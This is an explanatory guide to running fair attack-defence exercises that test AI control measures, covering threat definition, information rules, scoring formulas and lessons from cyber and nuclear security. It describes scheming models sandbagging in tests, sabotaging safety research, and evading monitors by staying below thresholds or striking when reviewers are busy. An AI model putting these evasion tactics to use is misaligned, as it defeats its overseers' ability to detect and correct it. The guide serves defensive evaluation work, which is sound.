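# How to design fair attack-defense exercises for testing AI control measures

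## What the exercise tests and what makes it fair

In an attack-defense exercise for AI control, one group of people plays an AI model that is trying to do harm, and another group runs the safeguards that should stop it. Developers and outside evaluators hold these exercises to estimate whether their safeguards would work against a model that was actually trying to do harm. The format comes from computer security, where armed forces, companies and universities have long had attackers and defenders compete on practice networks.

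The attackers play a *scheming model*, an AI model that pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Definitions of scheming differ slightly. The annotation guide in *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, requires both a long-term goal of self-protection or power and deliberate concealment. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches open sources for real incidents, counts any covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or deployers intend. The wider definition suits an exercise better because a defence has to stop a harmful action whatever its motive.

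It is unclear how dangerous such models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities, but too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control. As a precaution, developers therefore use *control measures*, such as monitoring, human review and limits on access, which should prevent harm even if the model is scheming. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) suggests that a leading developer might plausibly have extensive logs, automated flagging, people who examine a minority of cases in depth, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where a model can run code. That list is based partly on company documents and partly on assumption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with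 more than a hundred contributors, describes monitoring and intervention as nearly universal among frontier systems, though developers apply them with varying rigour. It also warns that monitors are imperfect and vulnerable to attack.

### Why people have to play the model

A scheming model could behave well during a test, so it isn't enough to let the model work under its safeguards and see whether it misbehaves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, says of behavioural tests in general that a misaligned model may pass by deliberately acting as its testers expect a well-aligned one to act.

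Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is honest if a scheming model would usually pass too. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model is scheming at 10 per cent, and believes that an honest model would always pass the test while a scheming one would pass 95 times in 100. After a pass, the developer should lower its estimate only to about 9.5 per cent. The problem is getting worse because models can now often detect that they are in a test, which the *Singapore Consensus* counts as a reason to trust test results less.

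In a *control evaluation*, the evaluators avoid the difficulty by assuming the worst about the model's intentions and asking what would happen. In the version that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes, a human *red team* takes over every model that the developer cannot assume to be honest and tries to cause harm despite the safeguards. With a coding assistant, for instance, the red team might try to slip flawed code past the defence. Because their job is to win, red-team members have much less reason than a scheming model to hide what they can do. The exercise tests only the safeguards, so a good result gives the developer no more reason than before to think its model is honest.

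The *blue team* designs and runs the defence. A *white team* referees. It writes the rules, controls what each side knows and decides what counts as a successful attack. These names come from cyber exercises. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (Seker, 2019) also has the white team set the objectives and the scenario, decide when each stage begins, and handle the scoring. Large cyber exercises add a green team for the infrastructure and a yellow team that keeps everyone informed. In a small exercise, the white team can do both jobs.

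### Four numbers

Suppose a coding assistant writes and edits software for a company. A *monitor*, in this case a program, reads each action before it takes effect and sends suspicious ones to a human reviewer, who approves or blocks them. During one day of the exercise, the assistant takes 10,000 actions, and the red team turns 50 of these into attacks. The monitor flags 45 of the attacks, along with 199 harmless actions. The reviewer blocks 40 of the flagged attacks and mistakenly approves the other five. The assistant finishes 360 ordinary tasks that day, compared with the 400 it would have finished without any defence.

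| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Share of attack attempts that the defence stops before harm is done | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Usefulness | Share of the model's ordinary work that still gets done with the defence in place | 360 of 400, or 90% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless actions that the monitor flags | 199 of 9,950, or 2% |
| Prevalence | Share of all actions that are attacks | 50 of 10,000, or 0.5% |

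The monitor caught 90 per cent of the attacks, but the defence contained only 80 per cent, because containment also depends on the reviewer. A containment score means little without a measure of usefulness, because a blue team can score 100 per cent by blocking every action, which would leave the company without a usable assistant.

With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the day's 244 flags would take one person about 20 hours to review at five minutes each. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (Iannacone and Bridges, 2019) describes a 1998 evaluation of intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for break-ins. DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored the evaluation. The organisers reported false alarms per day instead of a percentage to show readers how much of analysts' time the alarms would take. They judged that a detector with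 more than hundreds of false alarms a day was almost unusable, however many attacks it caught.

The prevalence of attacks is easy to overlook, and exercises nearly always make it unrealistic on purpose. In the example, almost one flag in five is a real attack. If only one action in a million were an attack in ordinary use, the same monitor would produce about 20,000 false alarms per attack, and only about one flag in 22,000 would be real. An exercise at that rate would need too many human reviews to be practical, so the red team attacks far more often than a real scheming model probably would. But a reviewer who finds an attack in every fifth or sixth flag is doing a different job from one who may not see an attack all year, so the containment rate from the exercise may not carry over to ordinary use.

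### Two meanings of fairness

People may call an exercise unfair for quite different reasons. A blue team may object that it faced harder attacks than its rival did, which is a complaint about *even-handedness*, the equal treatment of the defences under comparison. An outsider may object that the red team did nothing a real scheming model would do, which is a complaint about *realism*, or how faithfully the exercise represents the actual deployment.

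It is reasonable to want an exercise to treat defences equally and to test each against attacks adapted to it, but these aims conflict. Suppose a company is choosing between two defences for its coding assistant. Defence A relies on a monitor that closely reads all new code, and Defence B relies on tight limits on what the assistant can reach. The organisers write 50 attacks in advance, most of them flaws hidden in code, and run the same list against both. A contains 45 and B contains 30. This treats the defences equally, but a scheming model that knew how closely A reads new code would try something else. So the organisers run the exercise again and let the red team study each defence and choose its own attacks. This time A contains 25 and B contains 28, reversing the ranking. A's supporters reply that the red team happened to think of a better attack when it faced A, or simply worked harder,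 and the scores can't rule out either explanation.

These figures are invented, but attackers who adapt can make this much difference in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2018 case in which researchers had proposed a series of related defences for image-recognition systems, and within months another group fully defeated six of the seven with attacks designed specifically for them. The 1998 detector evaluation had a different problem. It treated entrants equally, because they all worked from the same simulated traffic containing hundreds of attacks. But Iannacone and Bridges report that critics later found traces of the simulation in the data that could bias the results. Critics also found that conspicuous but low-impact attacks made up a large part of the total and so weighed heavily in the scores.

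In Seker's account of cyber exercises, the red team should attack all the blue teams equally and follow a predefined scenario. In a "full live" exercise, however, it develops new strategies in response to each defence, which it cannot fully do while keeping to the scenario and treating the teams equally.

Which kind of fairness matters more depends on the decision. A company choosing between defences A and B needs even-handedness, though from a scripted test it will learn only which defence copes better with the script. A company that has one defence and must decide whether to switch the assistant on has nothing to compare, so it needs little besides realism. Most evaluators will want some of each, and can get it by combining *reference attacks*, a fixed set that every defence faces, with *free play*, in which the red team chooses and adapts its own attacks, as long as they report the two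 results separately.

The red team doesn't have to be exactly as strong as the real attacker for the exercise to be realistic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends giving the red team unrealistic advantages in stress tests of alignment methods, so that the test is harder than anything the evaluators expect to meet. The same reasoning applies to control measures, but an advantage that looks neutral may hurt one defence more than another. For example, if the white team shows the attackers exactly how the monitor works, this weakens Defence A a lot and Defence B hardly at all.

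### Training people and measuring defences

Most of the literature on cyber exercises is about teaching. The studies that Seker reviews mainly concern how students and staff learn from live attacks, and Iannacone and Bridges describe exercises as common in education and in organisations' self-assessment. They distinguish these exercises from penetration testing, in which security specialists probe a system and list its weaknesses. The list is very useful for repairs, but it does not quantify how secure the system is.

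Good teaching practice can spoil a measurement. In full live exercises, the white team usually invents new events as it sees how the blue team is doing. In training, it makes sense to give a team that is coping well something harder to do. In an exercise that compares defences, however, the better defence then faces harder attacks, and the scores converge. Planted weaknesses raise a similar problem. Seker describes blue teams that take over an unfamiliar network with built-in vulnerabilities. Participants learn a lot from this, but a developer wants to test its own monitor, reviewers and access rules.

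Organisers also disagree about scoring. According to Seker, blue teams are very likely to dispute their scores, because these usually depend on the white team's discretion. Some organisers say scoring is not the main purpose and do without it, as the European Union's Cyber Europe exercise does. NATO's Locked Shields keeps scores, and supporters of scoring say that competition motivates the players. The debate is reasonable for training, but it has almost no bearing on whether a score is accurate, which is the main thing an evaluator of control measures needs to know.

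Max Smeets and Brita Achberger point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises* that states also use exercises to signal what they can do. Readers of published results should keep in mind that an AI developer announcing a high containment rate may be doing the same.

### How far the cyber comparison goes

Cyber exercises remain the closest comparison to AI control exercises, and many of their lessons apply. In both, the attacker thinks and adapts, the defenders get more alarms than they have time to investigate, and someone has to referee. Both also take place on computers, which makes it easy to record what each side did. Smeets and Achberger consider this one of the main advantages of cyber exercises over other military exercises.

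Hackers usually have to break in, but the attacker here is a coding assistant that already has passwords and permissions from its owner, and nearly everything it does is honest work. It is more like an employee who has turned against the company than a foreign hacker.

Human and AI attackers also differ in whether the evaluator can repeat a test exactly. A human red team remembers its first attempt, so it cannot face the same situation afresh. With an AI attacker, the evaluator can copy and reset the model, run the same situation thousands of times, and estimate the containment rate with little statistical error. But that estimate applies only to the model tested and doesn't show how well the control measures would contain an attacker with different habits.

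A real scheming model can also exist in many copies. Suppose a defence contains 99 per cent of attacks, and 100 copies each try once, with independent chances of success. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If the copies instead act one after another, and the developer shuts them all down at the first attack it catches, harm occurs only if the first attempt succeeds, so the chance is 1 per cent. Copies of one model may well make the same choices, in which case their chances are not independent and the true figure is between 1 and 63 per cent. A deployment with a given containment rate can therefore be fairly safe or reckless, depending on how many attempts the model gets before anyone reacts.

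The most serious gap is probably capability. An organiser of a cyber exercise can hire people roughly as skilled as the criminals or spies they are imitating, but nobody can hire a person who works as fast as a current AI model or has read as much code. Another model can play the attacker, but if it is weaker than the one the developer worries about, the containment rate will overstate how strong the defence is, and a scheming model may deliberately underperform. A win for the red team still shows a real weakness in the defence, but a loss is less informative because a better attacker might have won. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly concludes that stress tests in general are better at establishing vulnerabilities than at providing guarantees.

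The short length of exercises is a smaller but real concern. Smeets and Achberger note that military cyber exercises rarely last more than a few days, while real campaigns may run for years, with many months between the first intrusion and the damage. A model in daily use could also spread an attack over months or years.

### Who needs the results

Until recently, such exercises were mainly for the developers themselves, but that is changing. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an external auditor. By the same date, the companies are to announce a process for introducing internal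 controls, partly to ensure that models do not gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 if their revenues exceed $500 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the Act, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law of its kind. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which include writing, publishing and following a framework. This framework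 must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. A developer could presumably pass the audit by writing an undemanding framework and complying with it.

The Act requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That category excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, so a monitor's failure in a staged attack is not a reportable incident of that type. This removes one possible reason for developers to avoid such tests. Neither the Act's audit provisions nor the White House dates specify how capable an attacker the safeguards must withstand.

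## Setting the threat and the rules

Before anyone drafts rules, the organisers need one sentence that the exercise can support or refute. Its general form is: *against an attacker with these abilities, this knowledge, this access and this budget, the defence keeps this harm below this level, at this usefulness.* The company with the coding assistant might fill it in like this:

> The defence stops at least 90 per cent of attempts by four experienced engineers and the best coding model on the market to get a hidden flaw into released code, while the assistant still finishes at least 90 per cent of its ordinary work. The attackers have read the monitor's design but do not know its thresholds. They can use only the assistant's ordinary permissions, and they have 200 hours and 50 attempts.

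Each blank becomes a rule. The abilities determine who may join the red team and which AI models may help it. The knowledge becomes the red team's briefing, and the access becomes a list of accounts and permissions. The budget covers hours, computing power and attempts. It should also specify whether the game ends when the blue team catches an attack, and whether the red team may choose not to attack a task, because a scheming model could wait for a good moment. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher sabotaged AI safety experiments while auditors tried to work out which ones, and how. The auditors identified even less of the sabotage when the researcher chose which experiments to attack instead of having to sabotage all of them, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

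The organisers should fix the pass mark for containment in advance and plan enough attempts to test it. To support a claim of 99 per cent containment at the usual 95 per cent confidence, the defence would have to stop about 300 independent attacks in a row. Fifty attempts could refute the claim if several attacks got through, but could not support it even if all were stopped. Usefulness has a required minimum, and a blue team that falls below it fails however many attacks it stops.

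### Writing down the attacker

American nuclear plants have planned their defences around a written description of an attacker since the late 1970s. This *design basis threat* describes the strongest attacker that a plant must be able to withstand, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews it regularly. The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, fills in much of the template. The attackers are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and know enough to find the equipment they need to attack. They have help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may disable alarms and join the fighting. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, can arrive by land or water, and may attack in one group or several. The threat also includes vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The NRC keeps the details, such as the number of attackers, from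 the public.

In the NRC's mock attacks, the attackers must stay within this description, so a plant that holds out has shown only that it can stop an attacker who fits it. By 2006 the NRC had also approved a voluntary additional attack, by a force that exceeds the official threat, for plants that clearly won their first two. AI developers would benefit from doing the same, because knowing where a defence breaks is more useful than knowing that it passed.

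A written threat can go badly out of date. In the 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC's threat consisted of three attackers and one insider who supplied information but took no part in the assault. It had hardly changed since the 1970s, when people generally assumed that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists did not want to die. The September 11, 2001 plot involved nearly 20 suicidal attackers. The NRC added vehicle bombs only after two incidents in 1993, and more attackers only after the 2001 attacks. A developer that releases several AI models a year can't wait for an incident before updating its threat, and should write a new one for each model.

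Designers may also be tempted to specify an attacker that the defence can beat. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined how the NRC revised the threat in 2003. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) calls the process generally logical, and the number of attackers stayed as the NRC's threat analysts had recommended. But the weapons changed after the analysts showed a draft to the industry's association, which objected to several of them and to the size of the vehicle bomb. The association wrote that defending against one weapon would initially cost each site $1 million to $7 million, and that another would make the plants' ballistic shielding obsolete. The analysts then cut the bomb to the size the association had proposed and dropped a number of the weapons. The commissioners who head the NRC removed two more, although the analysts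 had concluded that terrorists could plausibly use them.

NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed their minds because of further work on the intelligence and on what defences were reasonable, not because of the objections. GAO reached no conclusion about their motive, but found that the process made it look as if the industry had decided what it could feasibly defend against. The commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop. Officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, but criteria are meant to limit discretion.

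Designers can legitimately excuse a defender from some threats. Guards at a nuclear plant cannot shoot down aircraft, and World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the updated rule covers attacks by land, water and internet but not by air. However, if the description of the attacker leaves out a threat without saying so, readers will mistake the weaker attacker for the real one.

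The temptation is probably stronger for an AI developer, which may write the threat, build the defence and run the exercise itself. It can guard against this by separating its estimate of what a scheming model could do from its decision about what the defence must withstand. People who do not work on the defence should write the estimate. The published result should list any ability in the estimate that the defence was not required to withstand, and explain why it was left out.

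It would be a mistake for AI control exercises to copy one feature of the nuclear threat. The commissioners accepted that background checks, psychological evaluations and similar screening make an active insider less likely. The AI equivalent would be to assume a milder attacker because the model has passed its alignment tests. But the exercise exists because a scheming model could pass those tests, so passing them should not change the attacker the exercise assumes.

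The NRC's analysts based the number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells around the world, but nobody has a comparable record of attacks by scheming models. The NRC cannot test terrorists' abilities, but a developer can measure how well its own model writes code or finds security flaws. It makes sense to start from those measurements and add a generous margin, since the model may have underperformed in those tests.

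### Who knows what

Information can decide an exercise as easily as skill. The white team knows everything in this table and chooses what to tell the players.

| Information | If the red team knows it | If the blue team knows it | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defence's design | Favours red, most of all against a defence that relies on secrecy | No choice to make: blue built it | Tell red |
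| Its thresholds (how suspicious an action must look before the monitor flags it) | Strongly favours red, which can aim to stay just below them | No choice to make: blue set them | Withhold from red at first, then reveal for a second round |
| The tasks | Favours red, which can plan attacks around them | Favours blue, which can tune the monitor to them | Give both sides samples and keep the actual tasks back |
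| The list of forbidden outcomes | Slightly favours red, which wastes less effort | Favours blue, which can guard those outcomes and neglect the rest | Give red the full list and blue only broad categories |
| The timetable | Favours red, which can strike when reviewers are busy | Strongly favours blue, whose reviewers will be alert on the day | Tell red, and give reviewers only a long period in which attacks may come |

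The rules give the red team the design of the defence because a model that works inside the company may have read the monitor's code, or even written some of it. A defence that works only while its design stays secret therefore offers little protection. The blue team can keep its thresholds secret because the company can change them at short notice.

Leaks of the attack plan can also skew the results. At one mock attack on a nuclear plant, GAO noted a lapse in protecting the plan that may have helped the guards perform better.

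Organisers sometimes give both sides advantages and hope they cancel out. Shenoy and colleagues let their saboteur see the honest result of each experiment before sabotaging it, which a real AI saboteur might not be able to do. They also told the auditors that each project had a 50 per cent chance of being sabotaged, which is far more warning than a reviewer would normally get. Each choice has a good reason, but together they make it hard to say whether the true detection rate would be higher or lower than the measured one. Results are clearer when the red team gets all the advantages.

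### How access changes the result

AI researchers have studied access mainly through auditing games, in which a blue team examines models for a fault that a red team has planted. In an early example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues asked blue-team players to discover what objective a model had acquired in training. The game included no models without a planted fault, so it could not measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a fault in one.

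*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) added decoys. Its red team prepared two models that were *sandbagging*, or performing below their real ability in tests, and three harmless decoys. The blue team of three or four people had to tell them apart. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal activity, but it could not train them. It judged one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90 per cent sure that each of the three decoys was sandbagging, and it named one of the two real sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy.

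In the second phase, the same team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It got two out of five right, a small gain but still slightly worse than tossing a coin. Training helped the team catch the sandbagger it had recommended and clear one decoy, but the team also dropped its one correct accusation. Taylor and colleagues later found that, with time to train the models on the remaining tests, the team would probably have caught that model too and cleared a second decoy. The second phase therefore shows how much training access helped one hurried team that had already spent 160 hours on misleading evidence. A fresh team with more time might have benefited much more.

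In an informal commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom list factors that may have favoured each side. In the red team's favour, its models could underperform without reasoning about when to do so, whereas a real scheming model might reveal its intentions in its reasoning. The red team's models also probably did not think of themselves as sandbagging, which may have made some of the blue team's methods less effective, and the blue team was short of time. In the blue team's favour, the models may have had unusually strong internal traces of what they were doing, and their hidden abilities may have been easier to bring out than a real sandbagger's. All the tests also had answers that the blue team could check. One blue team and ten models, including those in the practice round, are too few to show which side had the overall advantage, but the organisers of every exercise should publish such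 a list.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) could isolate the effect of access better because their auditor was an AI agent, which could start afresh each time. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or almost 900 investigations per set. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best addition, a helper model that produced many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent.

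More access did not always help. Tools for looking inside the models worked on some of them, but were less effective overall than the best tools that worked from outside. One of the inside tools lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might have used the same tools better.

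These success rates do not carry over to control exercises, because an auditor can study a model for days, while a monitor has to judge an action before it takes effect. The finding about access probably applies, and to both teams. A rule that gives the red team the monitor's source code changes little if nobody on the team has time to read it. Organisers should record what access each side actually used and, if they have the resources, run the exercise with and without that access.

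### Starting inside

In many cyber exercises, the red team begins outside the network and has to break in. Phan (2020), in *Dispelling myths of red/blue cyber competition through metrics*, argues against this using a red team's records from CyberForce, a US college competition. The organisers planted 22 weaknesses for the 2019 event, but on average only about four worked against a blue team, and a fifth of the blue teams left no way in. Adding more or better people to the red team did not get it in.

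The exercise therefore rewarded students for finding and patching the planted weaknesses, but did not test whether they could read logs or notice and respond to an intruder. The red team's attacks covered only 11 of the 148 techniques in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. Even the winners thought the event was poor for learning, and one team that the attackers could not breach asked them to repeat their attacks with its defences lowered. Phan recommends an *assumed-breach* start, in which the attackers begin inside the blue team's systems. The blue team loses no points for the breach, and the exercise tests how it responds.

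The figures come from a single competition with five machines per team and about eight hours of attacks, so they may not apply to a large company network, which has many more ways in. The argument hardly depends on these figures in the case of AI control, because the coding assistant is already inside the network. A red team that spent its 200 hours breaking in would be testing the company's defences against outside attackers instead of against the assistant.

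But the red team should start with exactly the permissions that the assistant has on an ordinary working day. Defence B, which tightly limits access, would look worthless if the red team started beyond those limits. The exercise should assume that the model has bad intentions, but not that the access controls have already failed. If the company also wants to know what would happen after such a failure, it can run a separate round in which the red team starts with more access, and report those results separately.

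### Harm that a referee can recognise

The rules should list specific forbidden outcomes, because the teams will argue after every attack about whether it caused "serious harm." In the nuclear mock attacks, the attackers try to reach a *target set*, which GAO describes as the minimum equipment they would have to destroy or disable to cause a release of radiation. Referees can see whether the attackers reached it, and nobody has to damage a reactor. The coding assistant needs a similar list, with the evidence that would show each outcome had occurred. For example, a marked file turns up outside the sandbox, a planted flaw reaches the released code, or entries disappear from the monitor's log. The referees should inspect the systems directly because, as Phan points out, a red team cannot tell a service that the defenders have properly protected from one they have switched off.

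Changing the definition of harm can turn a lost exercise into a won one without any change to the defence. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would change the aim of plant security from preventing significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel to preventing a release of radiation above set dose limits. Target sets would count only if the official attacker could achieve them and the result would irreversibly exceed those limits. The NRC argues that this would suit new reactor designs, some of which have no conventional core, and that existing plants could comply by carrying on as before. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that could release more radiation than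 the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

Similarly, an AI developer could count an attack as successful when flawed code reaches a release, or only when the flaw would have hurt a customer. Harm to customers is what ultimately matters, but the referees would have to forecast it, and the blue team would dispute the forecast. It is better to score whether flawed code reaches a release and discuss the likely damage in the report.

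Definitions also need a gap between models that count as guilty and models that count as innocent. In the sandbagging game, a model counted as a sandbagger only if the red team could show that it was hiding at least 10 percentage points of performance on some test. An innocent decoy could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from. The red team left out some combinations of decoy and test where performance had dropped by around 10 points, because nobody could have ruled out sandbagging.

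Some harm leaves no obvious evidence. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the referees defined sabotage as a deliberate act that would make an experiment's main conclusion wrong. They excluded messy code, known logging failures, mistakes that the researcher corrected in time, and small errors that didn't change the conclusion. Even with this definition, the 25 auditors rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They fully identified 17 per cent of the sabotage they could have found. An AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 73 per cent on the first measure and 32 per cent on the second.

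The referees could mark these answers only because the saboteur had described every act of sabotage to them. Without those descriptions, they would presumably have struggled as much as the auditors did. A red team should therefore give the referees a sealed note before each attack, stating what the team will do and which forbidden outcome it is trying to cause. The note also prevents the team from later claiming an accidental bug as an attack.

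### Keeping the attack away from real systems

The red team should work on copies that have no connection to the internet or to the company's live systems, with invented customer data and passwords that work nowhere else. It should use harmless markers in place of working malicious code, as the NRC's mock attackers use laser equipment to simulate weapons. The rules should also list who is off-limits. At CyberForce, the red team could not attack the green team, whose members checked the emails that attackers might have used for phishing. After the exercise, the referees can use the sealed notes to find and remove every planted flaw.

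If the next step of an attack would lead out of the copy and into a real system, the red team should stop and show the referees what it would have done. The referees decide whether it would have worked, and if the attack needs to continue, they can grant the access inside the copy. This makes the exercise less realistic, but it is still worth doing. Mock attacks on nuclear plants have a similar limit, because the plants only simulate their calls to the police and so do not directly test how the police would respond. If an AI model plays the attacker, the barriers around the copy have to be technical, because the organisers cannot count on the model to obey a written rule.

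## Building the score

When an exercise ends, the referees know which attacks succeeded and how much ordinary work the model finished. The formula used to turn these results into a score can determine which defence wins. A switched-off system is perfectly secure but does no work, so the organisers also have to decide how much usefulness to give up for better containment.

### One set of matches, four success rates

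Results can depend heavily on the definition of a successful defence. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, an online platform for practising hacking. In each match, the two teams had 15 minutes and computers with the same weaknesses. Each team used two copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The red agent attacked the other team's computer, knowing only its network address, while the blue agent had full control of its own team's computer and tried to find and patch the weaknesses.

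The red agents broke into 13 of the 46 computers, or 28 per cent. How well the blue agents did depends on what counts as success:

| What counts as a successful defence | Teams, out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker did not get in | 33 | 72% |
| The blue agent patched at least one weakness | 25 | 54% |
| It patched a weakness and the service stayed fully available | 11 | 24% |
| All of these together | 7 | 15% |

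Defence seemed to have a clear advantage when Balassone and colleagues first compared the 54 per cent with the attackers' 28 per cent, but the advantage disappeared when the service also had to keep running. Blue agents often reduced their team's availability by changing settings unrelated to the weakness, such as those for remote login. Neither of the two lowest rates differs significantly from 28 per cent, although 46 teams are too few to show that attack and defence were equally hard. The 72 per cent, which is calculated from the number of break-ins, is the most favourable to defence because it includes computers whose blue agent fixed nothing but whose attacker failed.

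The platform's own points measured defence no better. Teams could earn up to 300 points for capturing files from the other computer and up to 200 for keeping their own services up. Of the 23 matches, 12 were draws, and in ten of the other 11 both teams had equal attack points, so uptime alone decided the winner. In one match, both blue agents patched a weakness and their teams finished with 0 and 50 points, while in another, neither blue agent found anything and both teams finished with 200.

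People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and current models are far more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, so these percentages are a poor guide to how attackers and defenders would perform today. But a better blue agent can still break a service while patching it, so the organisers have to decide how many points it should lose when that happens.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge formula

DARPA faced the same decision in its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. The organisers gave each system programs that it had never seen, all with planted weaknesses. For each program, the system had to produce a patched version and an attack that proved the original was vulnerable. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, set out the formula they designed for it:

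> score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability measured how well the patched program still worked, security measured how well it withstood attacks, and evaluation measured whether the system had produced a working attack of its own. The designers multiplied the three terms to signal that they mattered equally and that nobody could win by excelling at only one. The terms changed between the 2015 qualifier and the 2016 final.

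| Term | 2015 qualifier | 2016 final |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (0 to 1) | The lower of two scores, one for passing functional tests and one for performance (processor time, memory and file size). The first 10% of extra load is free, and 100% extra gives zero | The same, but elapsed time also counts and only the first 5% is free. A team that replaces a program scores zero on it for one round |
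| Security | 0 if the program stops none of the organisers' attacks, otherwise between 1 and 2 | 2, or 1 if any rival's attack succeeds |
| Evaluation | 2 for a working attack on the original program, otherwise 1 | 1 plus the share of rivals successfully attacked |

In the qualifier, a program's security score also rose if it stopped every attack that rival teams had submitted, provided it stopped at least one of the organisers' attacks. The designers added this condition because the contest was open to anyone online, and they feared that a team might register fake rivals and have them submit attacks it already knew how to stop.

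Price and colleagues checked the formula by calculating what four simple types of player would score. The figures for the final assume a single opponent who does nothing.

| Player | Qualifier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced: patches perfectly and attacks | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Defence only | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Offence only | 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Does nothing | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

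The formula worked as the designers wanted in the qualifier, where a pure attacker scored nothing, a pure defender could do reasonably well, and only a system that did both could get full marks. In the final, an idle player could score as much as a perfect defender. The designers had dropped the organisers' attacks, which were unlikely to work once teams had patched their programs, so a program's security score fell only if a rival successfully attacked it. Replacing a program also made it unavailable for a round. It therefore often made sense to wait for a successful attack before patching, and some teams delayed their patches.

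The blue team in an AI control exercise does not attack anyone, so the score does not need the evaluation term and is usefulness multiplied by containment. Reference attacks, like the organisers' attacks in the qualifier, can prevent a blue team from scoring well merely because the red team was busy elsewhere or performed poorly.

The Challenge's measure of availability is also worth copying. Each program's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of test cases and check the program's responses automatically. Organisers of a control exercise can similarly choose coding tasks that come with tests. They should count delay as well as errors, as the Challenge did, because an assistant that waits two days for a reviewer to approve each change may be useless.

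### How Locked Shields adds up its points

Locked Shields, NATO's annual exercise, adds points instead of multiplying them. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022) puts the technical categories at 65 to 75 per cent of the score. The rest is for skills such as reporting to commanders, legal analysis and dealing with the media.

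Within the technical part, keeping services up is worth as many points in total as resisting attacks. The organisers reason that uptime must be worth at least as much as defence, or teams would protect their systems by taking them offline. The red team usually tries to steal or alter data first and attacks availability only at the end, so a blue team that loses uptime has usually been too protective. The weights change from year to year, and NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) announced a redesigned system that rewards collaboration and resilience.

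The 2018 exercise is the best documented. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) reports that each blue team had to keep 1,425 services running and could earn up to 20,000 points for doing so, about a third of all the positive points. A team could lose roughly the same amount to successful attacks. The organisers gave each service a weight *W* according to its importance, and a service that was up for a fraction *U* of the time earned *W* to the power of *U* points. A service worth 1,000 points therefore earned only about 500 if it was up 90 per cent of the time. Pihelgas justifies this harshness by noting that companies commonly expect 99.9 per cent uptime.

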